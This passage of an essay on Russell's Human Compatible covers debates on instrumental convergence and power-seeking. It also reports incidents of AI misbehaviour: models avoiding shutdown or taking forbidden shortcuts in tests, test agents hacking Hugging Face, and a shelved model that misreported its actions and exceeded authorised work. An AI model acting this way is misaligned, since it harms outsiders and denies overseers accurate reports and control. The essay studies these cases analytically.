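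LeCun said that people had been correcting bad objectives for thousands of years, by teaching children how to behave and by using laws to restrain companies and governments, which he described as superhuman entities. He argued that machines should be easier to correct, because their owners can change the objective directly. He wanted part of a machine's objective to be trainable, so that its handlers could correct it without reprogramming the machine. As a successful example, he said that Facebook had stopped maximising click-through several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

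Russell replied that this supported his point. Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, but only after putting it into a system that reached billions of people. He also disputed LeCun's claim that existential threats have to be designed as such. Fossil-fuel companies set out to make a profit without intending to endanger humanity, and Russell thought they had outwitted everyone who tried to stop them.

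The Facebook case partly supports both sides. A large company chose an objective that it later abandoned, so LeCun cannot assume that competent people avoid such mistakes. But the company was able to change the objective, and the algorithm did nothing to prevent it. LeCun's remedy works for systems like that. A machine that can anticipate a correction is harder to correct, because a new objective could keep it from fetching the coffee, just as being switched off would. Russell's remedy, making the machine unsure of its objective, was meant to remove its reason to resist.

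LeCun also thought the discussion was premature. He said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance and then ran them, so the systems could not invent new strategies in the real world. Until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, he said, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) quotes a similar point from a book by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who wrote that robots still struggled with doorknobs and that worrying about superintelligence was like people in the fourteenth century worrying about traffic accidents.

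Near the end, LeCun suggested that he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update an objective and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective that nobody could change.

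By the end they were arguing much less about whether a harmful subgoal could arise than about whether people would have time to correct it. Past experience may not settle this because, as Bengio wrote in his last comment, more powerful agents can more easily exploit a flaw in their objectives, and each flaw does more damage, which leaves less time to react. LeCun suggested using equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives. Bengio pointed out that in existing systems where one network judges another, the judge tends to be biased, so the idea needed much more research.

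### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Alex Turner spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove a version of instrumental convergence and had not finished when the debate began. He later called the exchange confused. Nobody had specified an environment and a range of possible objectives for the machine, then asked how likely it was that seeking power would be the best plan. Russell had proved his point for one reward function in an environment he had designed, and Zador had replied by changing the environment, so neither result shows whether seeking power is usually the best plan.

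*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) fixed the environment and compared reward functions. Turner explained the method with small examples in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. In one, an agent can eat candy or wait, and if it waits, it can then choose chocolate or hugging a friend. Once it chooses any of these three, it stays with that choice for ever. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1.

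An agent that cares only about the next moment is equally likely to prefer candy or waiting, but one that cares about the long run wants the best of the three endings. Two of those endings are available only if it waits, so waiting is the best choice for two-thirds of the reward functions. Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent can do on average across many possible goals. In the long run, the agent can expect a reward of 1/2 per step with one ending available, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three.

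Shutdown is an ending with no further choices. If it is one of 100 possible endings, and the agent can reach the other 99 only by staying on, then staying on is best for 99 per cent of these reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one action leads to options that include a copy of everything another action offers, the first action tends to be optimal for more reward functions. They traced this tendency to the structure of the environment, which counters the objection that the worry comes from treating machines like people.

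But there are exceptions, such as a small environment Turner built in which, if the rewards are chosen in a particular way, about 91 per cent of agents would do best to move to a dead end. LeCun's main reply also still holds, because people do not choose objectives at random. If they train a machine to value shutting down on command, knowing that most other machines would refuse does not help predict what that machine will do.

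Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, developed this objection. The theorem describes what would happen if an agent's rewards were shuffled among the possible states, but an agent acts on the rewards it actually has. Thorstad also proposed replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. Dreamland contains so many options that, by the same theorem, most agents should prefer it to staying in the world. If they would, designers have an easy way to make machines harmless. If they would not, because a sensible agent would see that all these states are much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict an agent's behaviour.

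Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that most agents would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that machines would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. This is a good criticism of reading too much into the theorem, but Russell worries about machines whose objectives leave out most of what people care about. Such a machine would lack the concerns that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank.

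Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but thought it might predict little. Without knowing an agent's goals, one cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power, since a workshop is more useful for some goals and a laboratory for others. The prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. If so, the theory is more informative about the superintelligent machines Russell had in mind than about an ordinary coffee robot.

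All of this concerns agents that choose well according to their goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up, extended the result from perfect optimisers to a wide range of decision-making methods. But in 2023 Turner added a note to his explanation of the original theorem, calling it correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". By then he thought it gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what a trained system will do.

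### What tested systems do

In some early experiments, language models reportedly often sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) write in *Instrumental Choices* that later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to prompt wording. They designed seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. Some shortcuts involved avoiding a shutdown or taking extra resources. They ran ten models on eight versions of each task, three times each, for 1,680 runs.

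The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the basic version, or about 33 extra cases, with 210 runs of each version. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

These results fit part of what each side said in 2019. Some models broke rules more often when they could not finish the task otherwise, as Russell's argument would predict. But most did not, even when they could not succeed within the rules, so the behaviour is not inevitable. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the shortcuts do not necessarily reflect strategic planning against people. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) likewise warns that a small model's preference for continuing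 over stopping in invented scenarios does not demonstrate a motive to preserve itself.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control* reports that OpenAI attributed the hack to the models becoming excessively focused on solving the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked, and less at stealing the answers.

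On either account, the agents harmed outsiders to get a result on a test, though no one had given them a drive to dominate. That supports Russell's claim that an ordinary objective can lead to harmful subgoals. It also makes LeCun's 2019 argument that AI systems had no way of devising new strategies in the real world out of date. But the attack is weak evidence about self-preservation, because neither account describes it as an attempt to avoid shutdown. The test also measured hacking skill, so the agents were already looking for ways into computer systems, unlike an agent asked to fetch coffee.

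LeCun, who has left Meta to start a company called AMI Labs, told Fortune in October that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He also called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded". Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blamed leaky test environments for the recent incidents with rogue agents. In El Destape's *Está delirando*, he says that the agents did what their designers had built them to do and that better isolation could have prevented the problem. He is more worried that large companies will shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors.

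Russell could agree with much of this diagnosis, since he describes the standard model as a machine that does exactly what its objective rewards. The incident is more relevant to LeCun's old question about why anyone would leave out safeguards. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. If the report is accurate, competent people left out safeguards because they were in a hurry, much as Mallah had expected in 2019.

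The outcome is less damaging to LeCun's belief that people can correct mistakes as they appear. Hugging Face limited the breach, although at first it did not know where the attack was coming from. If LeCun's explanation is right, such incidents should also become rarer as companies improve their test environments. Bengio worried that more capable agents would get better at exploiting whatever gaps remained, and one contained attack is not enough to tell whether the test environments or the agents will improve faster.

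## The objection that intelligence brings common sense

LeCun and Zador thought intelligence gives a machine no goals of its own, so people can choose harmless ones. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, then at Portland State University, was equally calm, but for nearly the opposite reason. In her essay *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, which *The New York Times* published on 31 October 2019, she argued that goals develop together with intelligence, so a generally intelligent machine would have the common sense not to do what Russell feared.

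Mitchell criticized an example from an article Russell had written for the same newspaper. In the example, a superintelligent climate control system is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. She thought this machine made no sense. Bostrom had defined superintelligence as far exceeding the best human brains in almost everything, including general wisdom and social skills, but the machine in Russell's example lacks the common sense to see that nobody wanted this.

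### Mitchell's argument

Mitchell claims that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, in which emotions, desires and a sense of self are hard to separate from the rest. Even apparent defects, such as irrational biases, may be necessary, because intelligence evolved largely to let people live in groups. She expects any machine with general intelligence to be similarly integrated. Its objectives would develop along with its other qualities as it took part in human society, and its values and social judgement would constrain how it pursued them.

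She also doubts that such a machine would keep all the advantages of a computer. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". A person's neurons perform elaborate calculations, but nobody can use them directly to add up a grocery bill. Early language models fitted this guess fairly well. They made mistakes when multiplying long numbers, although the chips they ran on did billions of multiplications a second. But developers could give the models a calculator, so this limitation probably offers people little protection.

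Mitchell believed that general intelligence can't exist without these apparent shortcomings, but she wrote, "I can't prove it". She was less guarded about timing, and said that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". She does not argue for that forecast in the essay, and the rest of her case does not depend on it. Russell has since moved to a much shorter estimate.

Mitchell's argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. She may well be right that people's values and intelligence develop together, but children are born with dispositions that evolution shaped for living among other people. A machine without those dispositions might spend years in human society, learn a great deal about people, and still end up with goals quite different from theirs. Mitchell also says that people won't be able simply to "insert" objectives into such a machine. Researchers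 who worry about inner alignment agree, and this difficulty is one of the reasons for their concern.

David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, had made a similar complaint four weeks earlier in *Nature*. In his review, "Raging robots, hapless humans", he wrote that Russell had not convinced him that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. Russell quotes that phrase with approval from *The Economist*'s review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. One of Russell's imagined machines asphyxiates humanity to make the oceans less acidic, and Leslie saw no intelligence in such a machine.

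### Can intelligence go with any goal?

The opposing view, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. Russell credits the underlying idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. His example is that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. Reinforcement learning algorithms likewise work with any reward signal, whether it counts paper clips or known digits of pi.

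The thesis is most convincing if intelligence means what Bostrom meant by it. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, from Notes from the Circus, gives his working definition as roughly a capacity for instrumental reasoning, or finding effective means to an end. Being good at that clearly doesn't determine which end a system pursues.

Mitchell means something broader. In *Existential risk from AI*, a 2021 episode of Jeremie Harris's podcast, she said of the orthogonality thesis, "I just don't believe that at all". She thought that AI researchers imagine intelligence as a brain in a vat, which receives input and produces output but never grows up in a culture. In her view, people probably have big brains because they had to predict and understand other members of their group. She would bet that no machine could reach human intelligence without something like growing up in a culture, though she added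 that she might be wrong.

Part of this dispute is about the word "intelligent". When Steven Pinker raised much the same objection, Russell suggested dropping the word and calling the machine a "superoptimizer". Leslie can reasonably refuse to call the ocean-saving machine intelligent, but that would not stop it from asphyxiating people. A definition can't settle the factual question of whether a machine could become powerful enough to do enormous harm without the social judgement that Mitchell counts as part of intelligence.

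The thesis is also weaker than people sometimes assume. If it is true, a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible, but people may still be unlikely to build one. Mitchell's argument is more persuasive as a prediction about the machines people will make. Developers want machines that can drive among pedestrians and clean people's houses, and such machines will have to understand people fairly well. Language models, which learn from human writing, already interpret most requests sensibly. Someone who asks a chatbot how to reduce carbon dioxide, for example, will get suggestions about power stations and forests.

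Harris asked Mitchell about sociopaths, who seem to combine intelligence with a lack of concern for others. She replied that they are not devoid of emotion and grew up among people, but have "some kind of deficit". She agreed that they can function very well in society, be fairly intelligent and cause great damage. This is quite a large concession, because if one deficit can have this effect in someone with a human brain and a human childhood, it is hard to be confident that an intelligent machine with neither would be concerned for others.

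Harris then described a less obvious danger, in which a machine finds a solution no human would have thought of and nobody notices its harmful side effect in time. Mitchell called this a good counter-argument and gave the example of Bitcoin, whose brilliant inventors may not have foreseen how much environmental damage it would do. She said that existing machines could already cause this kind of trouble, as in stock market flash crashes, and that giving autonomy to unintelligent machines was a much bigger threat than superintelligence. Common sense protects people best against harms that anyone would recognise, but Russell's more careful examples involve harms that are harder to recognise.

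### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Mitchell and Leslie, like Rodney Brooks, find it hard to believe that a machine could understand people and still do something dreadful to them. Russell's answer to Brooks also applies to Mitchell and Leslie, because understanding what someone wants is different from wanting them to have it. A good chess player, for example, knows what the opponent is trying to do and uses that knowledge to prevent it.

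Suppose the climate machine scores its plans only by how much carbon dioxide they remove. Killing everyone scores 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, while replacing power stations and planting forests is certain to score 60. The machine's model of people includes their wish to live, so it predicts that they will fight back. If their resistance would leave the deadly plan with a 50 per cent chance of success, its expected score is 50, and the machine chooses the power stations and forests. A machine powerful enough to have a 90 per cent chance of success would try to kill everyone, because the expected score would be 90.

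In both cases the machine understands human values, but that understanding only makes it prudent. It will hold back at 90 per cent only if human lives count in its score. Subtracting 1,000 for killing everyone would be enough, but a designer would then have to think of every other harm too.

Mitchell might answer that real minds do not work like this. When most people see a child in pain, they understand the pain and want to stop it at the same time, without consulting a separate list of goals. We don't know whether a machine that learns to predict people must also come to feel for them, but the little evidence there is suggests it need not. Mitchell told Harris that social media platforms already predict people "all too well", though she thought they did so by association, without a rich model of human behaviour.

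Russell's proposal would also benefit from the common sense Mitchell expects. Under his third principle, machines learn what people want from their behaviour, and a machine that understood people well would draw better conclusions from it. The first principle would then give the machine a reason to use that understanding on their behalf. If Mitchell is right that any machine with that understanding would already have such a reason, the first principle is unnecessary but harmless.

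### Pinker's version

Pinker and Russell discussed the risk at length in June 2020, in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI*. Pinker accepted the orthogonality thesis, which Mitchell rejected. He said that what you want and how to get it are "logically independent" questions, and called the thesis a "fancy-schmancy" name for Hume's distinction. He used the thesis, much as LeCun and Zador had, to argue that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone. Russell replied that no serious thinker he knew of believed that a will to dominate was the problem.

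Pinker had a different objection to stories in which a machine does harm as a side effect, such as one that gives everybody tumours to look for a cure for cancer. He called them self-refuting because they require designers idiotic enough to give a machine one vague goal and control over the planet's infrastructure without testing it, and a machine idiotic enough to pursue that goal regardless of everything else. A machine that pursued a single goal would, he said, be "self-evidently unintelligent". He pointed out that nobody designs a car just to get from A to B as fast as possible, and that cars also have brakes, mufflers and catalytic converters.

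That last claim is hard to reconcile with Hume's view that reasoning can't tell anyone what to want. If Hume is right, a machine can pursue one bad goal very effectively without reasoning badly. Pinker's objection therefore depends on the designers being sensible.

Russell answered that the number of goals is irrelevant. However many goals a machine has, they combine into one ranking of possible futures, and people will always leave things out of it. If they list a thousand things that matter, they have probably missed another million. A powerful optimiser will then tend to push the omitted things to extremes, because doing so gains a little more of what they listed.

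Suppose a machine runs a building and has a limited supply of electricity to share between heating, lighting and ventilation. Its designers reward it for warmth and light but forget about air. Any electricity used for ventilation lowers the score, so the machine uses none. The designers can add ventilation to the list once people complain of headaches, but the machine will then cut back on whatever the list still omits. Pinker's own example, the car, has a similar history. Manufacturers began fitting catalytic converters widely only in the 1970s, after people had been breathing exhaust fumes for decades. The example also supports Pinker, since people did eventually fix the problem.

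Pinker also wanted engineers to "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control over anything. Russell agreed, but doubted that testing would give much confidence. Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in the arithmetic. Testing a superhuman machine properly would mean simulating the whole world and every way the machine might use it. Pinker replied that the world's complexity would also make superintelligence hard to achieve, because a machine can't foresee chaotic human reactions either, and has to learn about the physical world by slow experiment. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which the machine's plans never fail, but a machine that sometimes makes mistakes could still be dangerous.

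Russell again used the fossil fuel industry as his example, as he had in the debate with LeCun. Following the inventor Danny Hillis, he described a corporation as an algorithm, and so as something like an existing superintelligent machine. Pinker argued more simply that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the harm. The two accounts are compatible, but Pinker's is a useful correction, because customers already wanted petrol and the industry had little need to outwit them.

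At one point Pinker came close to Mitchell's view. He said it takes little to get from reason to morality, because anyone who needs to persuade other people can't insist that only their own interests count, since there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". But he said this holds only if our interests depend on how others treat us, which is true of nearly every human being. A machine powerful enough to do without people's cooperation would not meet that condition, just as the climate machine was no longer deterred once its chance of success was high enough.

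Pinker and Russell also disagreed about which risks deserve attention. Pinker objected to arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an almost infinite harm, because they would justify spending money on protection against "toxic killer gerbils". He thought clever people were wasting their "worry budget" on AI when they could be working on climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Russell asked whether Pinker would still dismiss the gerbils if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them. This seems a sufficient answer to the gerbil comparison, but it does not show how much attention AI should get compared with a pandemic, and one was already under way in June 2020.

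Despite all this, their forecasts were similar. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict further development or find out how to make AI safe. But he thought this would happen only if people talked about how things could go wrong. He was reasonably confident that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the century, an estimate he called more cautious than that of most experts.

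### GPT-6.1 Astra

By 2026, some AI systems could help test the objection. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond the work users had authorised without checking with them first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

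NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the same model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Yet it was worse at staying within the limits of its job, which one would not expect if judgement came with ability. The two changes may be connected, since a system that gives up less easily will reach more of the points where it ought to stop and ask.

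This case supports only limited conclusions. Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not say which two. An inaccurate report of finished work can also be a mistake rather than a lie, and OpenAI did not show publicly that the model understood the limits it overstepped. Chatbots can readily explain why an employee should report honestly and stay within their authority, but showing that this model knew those rules and broke them anyway would require testing both its understanding and its behavior.

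The tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues come closer, because some models took forbidden shortcuts, though only in a small minority of runs. This is evidence that a system can have information about what people want without reliably acting on it, but not that these systems have goals of their own that are hostile to people.

OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The company evidently hopes to change the model's behavior without reducing its abilities. If that works, it will be modest evidence that ability and behavior can vary separately. That would be worrying, but also reassuring, because it would mean that developers can improve a system's behavior.

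Pinker could also say he was partly right, because OpenAI tested the model, disliked the results and did not release it, as he expected sensible engineers to do. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during a test, so a developer can't assume that nothing will go wrong before release.

### Mitchell's view of newer systems

Mitchell has followed this behaviour closely. In July 2025 her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, announced that her last column for *Science* was about why chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were misbehaving, under a headline that mentioned lying, gaslighting and blackmail. In March 2026 she said that AI still lacked common sense, self-awareness and a grounding in the real world, according to KPCW's *AI sounds smart but still doesn't understand* (2026). She has not concluded that Russell was right about superintelligence. She saw the real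 danger in people's growing trust in machines that imitate human thinking without having it.

This gives her an answer to the evidence from 2026. Her claim was about machines with general intelligence, so if these systems lack it, their bad behaviour can't refute her. The answer is consistent, but it makes the original argument much less comforting, because people would be safe from a machine that had common sense but would still have to deal with all the powerful machines that came before it.

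In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) describes AI systems that do brilliantly on some problems but fail surprisingly on others that look similar. People who are good at one thing are often good at related things, but this pattern does not hold for AI. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

In 2019 Mitchell argued that the parts of intelligence can't easily be separated. Jagged intelligence shows that they can be separate, at least in the machines people have built so far. Such a system could be excellent at breaking into computers and poor at judging when it shouldn't. Mitchell would not call it superintelligent. She would probably advise against trusting it with much autonomy, and Russell would too.

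## How the press, general readers and institutions received the book

Most reviewers accepted Russell's warning about superintelligent machines, which Mitchell and David Leslie rejected. They thought he had explained the danger clearly, and several enjoyed his jokes. They paid less attention to the three principles, and those who discussed the principles usually described them without asking whether they would work.

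### Newspapers and trade magazines

Ian Sample, in *The Guardian*, called the book "convincing" and "the most important book on AI this year". Richard Waters of the *Financial Times* praised its "bracing intellectual rigour", and Matthew Hutson wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that it "goes deep while sparkling with dry witticisms". These judgments don't establish that uncertainty about human preferences would make a machine safe.

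James McConnachie was less satisfied, writing in *The Times* that the book was "fascinating and significant" but "not quite the popular book that AI urgently needs", because its technical parts were too difficult and its philosophical parts too easy. He had a point if he was thinking of the chapter on serving many people. It covers envy, malice, the size of future populations and how to compare people's feelings, and philosophers have written whole books on each.

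Two trade magazines, which librarians and booksellers often rely on to decide what to buy, gave quite different impressions of the book. Kirkus Reviews (2019) describes machines that would ask permission, do trial runs and accept correction, but leaves out their uncertainty, which is Russell's reason for expecting them to behave this way. The review calls Russell accessible but warns that some readers will find his explanations challenging.

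Jim Hahn, in Library Journal (2019), did not mention the principles. He recommended the book to technology enthusiasts as "the right guide at the right time" and treated the chapter on misuse as its most important chapter. He presented autonomous weapons, surveillance and automation as early signs of a conflict between people and superintelligent machines. This blurs Russell's distinction between machines that act against their owners' wishes and machines that do harm because they do what their owners want, such as a drone that kills on its owner's orders.

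### Reviewers who discussed the proposal

Thomas Hemphill's review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was the most favorable to the principles. He found the book "very accessible", explained the principles one by one and applauded all three. He did not ask what happens when a machine has finished learning or when its model of people is wrong.

Hemphill wanted to separate Russell from the precautionary principle, which he said people had used for political reasons to hold back useful technology. He called Russell's approach "responsible innovation", in which everyone involved in developing a technology shares responsibility for its effects. This was a fair reading in 2019, when Russell thought it was too early for a law requiring AI to be safe. By 2026 Russell wanted companies to demonstrate that a system was safe before going ahead, which is much closer to the precautionary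 principle.

The computer scientist John Gilbey was more guarded in Times Higher Education (2019). He thought Russell had chosen a "well-argued middle ground" between abandoning AI and letting it develop unchecked, and he called the principles a potential strategy. But he said Russell's vision was "far from a road map", and he expected building benevolent and unbiased machines to remain difficult far into the future.

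Mark Vernon, a psychotherapist who reviewed the book for the Church Times (2019), questioned the second principle. He presumed that Russell's uncertain machines were technically possible but doubted that people could live with them. He wrote that people find doubt hard to bear and that those who can afford to build AI tend to have clearly specified goals in life. His first point seems mistaken, because in Russell's proposal the machine is what is uncertain. His second point is stronger, because a company that wants more sales may see little reason to pay for a machine that is uncertain whether more sales are what people really want.

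Vernon also thought that AI research reduces intelligence to making decisions, and so leaves out the imaginative intelligence of Jane Austen or Bach and the spiritual intelligence of Dante. His greatest fear was that people who depended on machines would forget what it means to be human. Russell shares some of this concern and writes that people will need to get better at "the art of life itself", but Vernon found little in the book about what that would involve.

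### Making the risk sound normal

Scott Alexander argued in his *Book Review* that the book was important partly because of its author. He called it an "artifact", proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had filled this role since 2014, but Bostrom was a philosopher, whereas Russell had written the leading textbook on AI. Alexander half-jokingly cited Arthur C. Clarke's rule that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right.

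Russell's reputation made the worry harder to dismiss as science fiction, but it is poor evidence that he was right about the danger, because Yann LeCun was just as distinguished and disagreed with him. Clarke's rule does not settle their dispute either, because LeCun's objection was that sensible people would not build superintelligent machines without safeguards, not that such machines were impossible.

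Alexander also admired how ordinary Russell made the subject seem. Bostrom had worked through outlandish scenarios, including one where an AI freezes everybody because that might not count as killing them. Alexander could imagine his own mother reading *Human Compatible* and agreeing with it without ever becoming alarmed. The book still contains strange ideas, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction that cyberspace will teem with "unhuman superminds". But Russell starts with Facebook and self-driving cars, and his superintelligent machine is usually Robbie, who does Harriet's shopping or books her appointments. Alexander thought this worked very well, though he had doubts about some of the present-day harms that Russell used to introduce the subject.

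Russell had reason to be careful about tone. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, Kanta Dihal (2020) retells his story of a World Economic Forum meeting where someone asked him when superintelligence might arrive. He stressed that his answer was off the record and guessed that it would be within his children's lifetime. Within two hours, the *Daily Telegraph* published his remarks with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

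Alexander wrote briefly but enthusiastically about the proposal. He found it inspiring to see researchers make gradual progress on a problem that Bostrom had mostly shown to be hard, and he left the mathematics to others. He noticed a further difficulty with the example in which Harriet values paperclips differently at weekends. If Robbie considered every possible pattern, it might learn only what a paperclip is worth to her at 12:08 a.m. on 14 January, when she is standing in her bedroom. Russell admits in the book that there is "no working example" of a machine that solves this kind of problem, but says the general idea fits within current thinking about machine learning. Alexander found this "half-meaningless and half-reassuring".

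### A couple of bright people

Russell ends his chapter on the sceptics with a joke by Alexander, who quoted it at the end of his own discussion of the chapter and added, "I couldn't have put it better myself." In the joke, sceptics and believers both think that a couple of bright people should start work on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. They differ only in the order in which they make the two points.

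Dihal, who led a project at Cambridge on how different cultures imagine AI, praised Russell's writing and thought the book gave one of the clearest explanations of AI for newcomers. She mainly objected that too many people were writing about superintelligence when existing AI already treated people unjustly, invaded their privacy and used a lot of electricity. She was happy for a few brilliant people to study superintelligence, but "this skeptic thinks the emphasis should fall on 'a few.'" She thought today's children faced a much greater danger from climate change or a world war.

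She gave no figures for this comparison, and where another researcher would do the most good also depends on how many people already work on each problem. Two of her smaller criticisms are less fair. She found Russell's definition of intelligence confusing, but the sentence she quoted is his definition of *beneficial* machines. She also wrote that he seldom discusses what AI is good for, though the Kirkus reviewer had noticed his discussion of home robots for the elderly and tutors for children.

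In *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson similarly took Russell to be saying that there was still plenty of time and asking for only a few people to look into the problem. Russell's guess in the book of about eighty years until superintelligence gives this reading some support, but in the same passage he warns that it could arrive quite suddenly if only one more breakthrough is needed. Hanson's description soon became outdated. By 2026 Russell was discussing a moratorium, which would require far more than a few people.

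### Endorsements and the launch

Two winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, endorsed the book before it came out. Alex Turner quotes both in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*. Judea Pearl wrote that it had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns" and contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists". Yoshua Bengio called the book essential reading and described the problem as machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called it the most important book he had read in quite some time, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023).

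Publishers print only favourable endorsements, so these do not show what researchers in general thought. Pearl's is still informative because he said he had changed his mind, and because he gave Russell's authority as a reason to take the book seriously, the effect Alexander described. Pearl and Bengio endorsed Russell's account of the danger, but neither mentioned his remedy.

Turner made a similar distinction, doubting that the research programme would work but considering the book a key tool for outreach. He thought it would help AI professionals avoid "classic missteps", though he wished Russell had been "a little less sassy" with LeCun. One commenter on his review wondered why Russell did not describe his programme in more technical detail or spend more time with AI safety specialists. Another replied that Russell had been talking to academics and policymakers and writing a book.

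The judges of the *Financial Times* and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award longlisted *Human Compatible* in August 2019, two months before it went on sale. On publication day, a staff member at Russell's centre asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum who planned to read the book to order it straight away, saying that the first few weeks seemed very important for a book's success. The staff member also asked for genuine reviews on Amazon and Goodreads, even if unfavourable, because having many reviews would help people find the book.

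### What readers thought

By March 2026, the book had 5,005 ratings on Goodreads, a website where readers rate and discuss books. The average was just over 4 out of 5 stars. About 76 per cent of the ratings were four or five stars, and fewer than 4 per cent were one or two. The launch appeal probably had little effect on a total this large, but the ratings still come only from people who chose to read a book about AI and then to rate it. They also don't show whether readers liked the proposal, the warning or the humour.

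The written reviews are more useful for that, but the site ranks them, so the first few are not a random sample. One complaint was that parts of the book were hard to get through. A reader named Max found it drier than other popular books on AI and thought the sections on logic and ethics could get tedious. Sebastian Gebski loved the book but found it occasionally too thorough even for him.

Max liked Russell's ideas for controlling AI, but he also thought it naive to expect every company and country to adopt them, and a single rogue system could do great damage. Russell sees the same problem and therefore wants to stop malicious systems early, but his principles include no way to make anyone follow them.

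Manny, another reader, thought the proposal was better than anything else he had seen but wasn't sure he believed it. He found the off-switch example comforting but asked whether the method would still work for billions of people with conflicting aims. The next day, he finished *A Theory of Justice*, in which the philosopher John Rawls criticises utilitarianism, and added that Russell's version of it now seemed "particularly brutal". Rawls objected to making some people worse off just because others gain more. A machine that simply added up everybody's well-being would take 10 units from one person to give 2 units to each of six others, because the total would rise by 2. Russell regards moral rules only as a means to good consequences, so he has no firm rule against this.

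Some readers were less worried. Jen, who recommended the book alongside Bostrom's, said it was the first she had read that offered "an actionable solution", and left it to more qualified people to decide whether the solution was possible. The data scientist Robin Lovelace gave the book five out of five in *Human compatible book review*. He first heard of Russell's ideas on a *Guardian* podcast in October 2019 and had never read a book on the subject, so he was the kind of lay reader Russell hoped to reach.

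### The textbook

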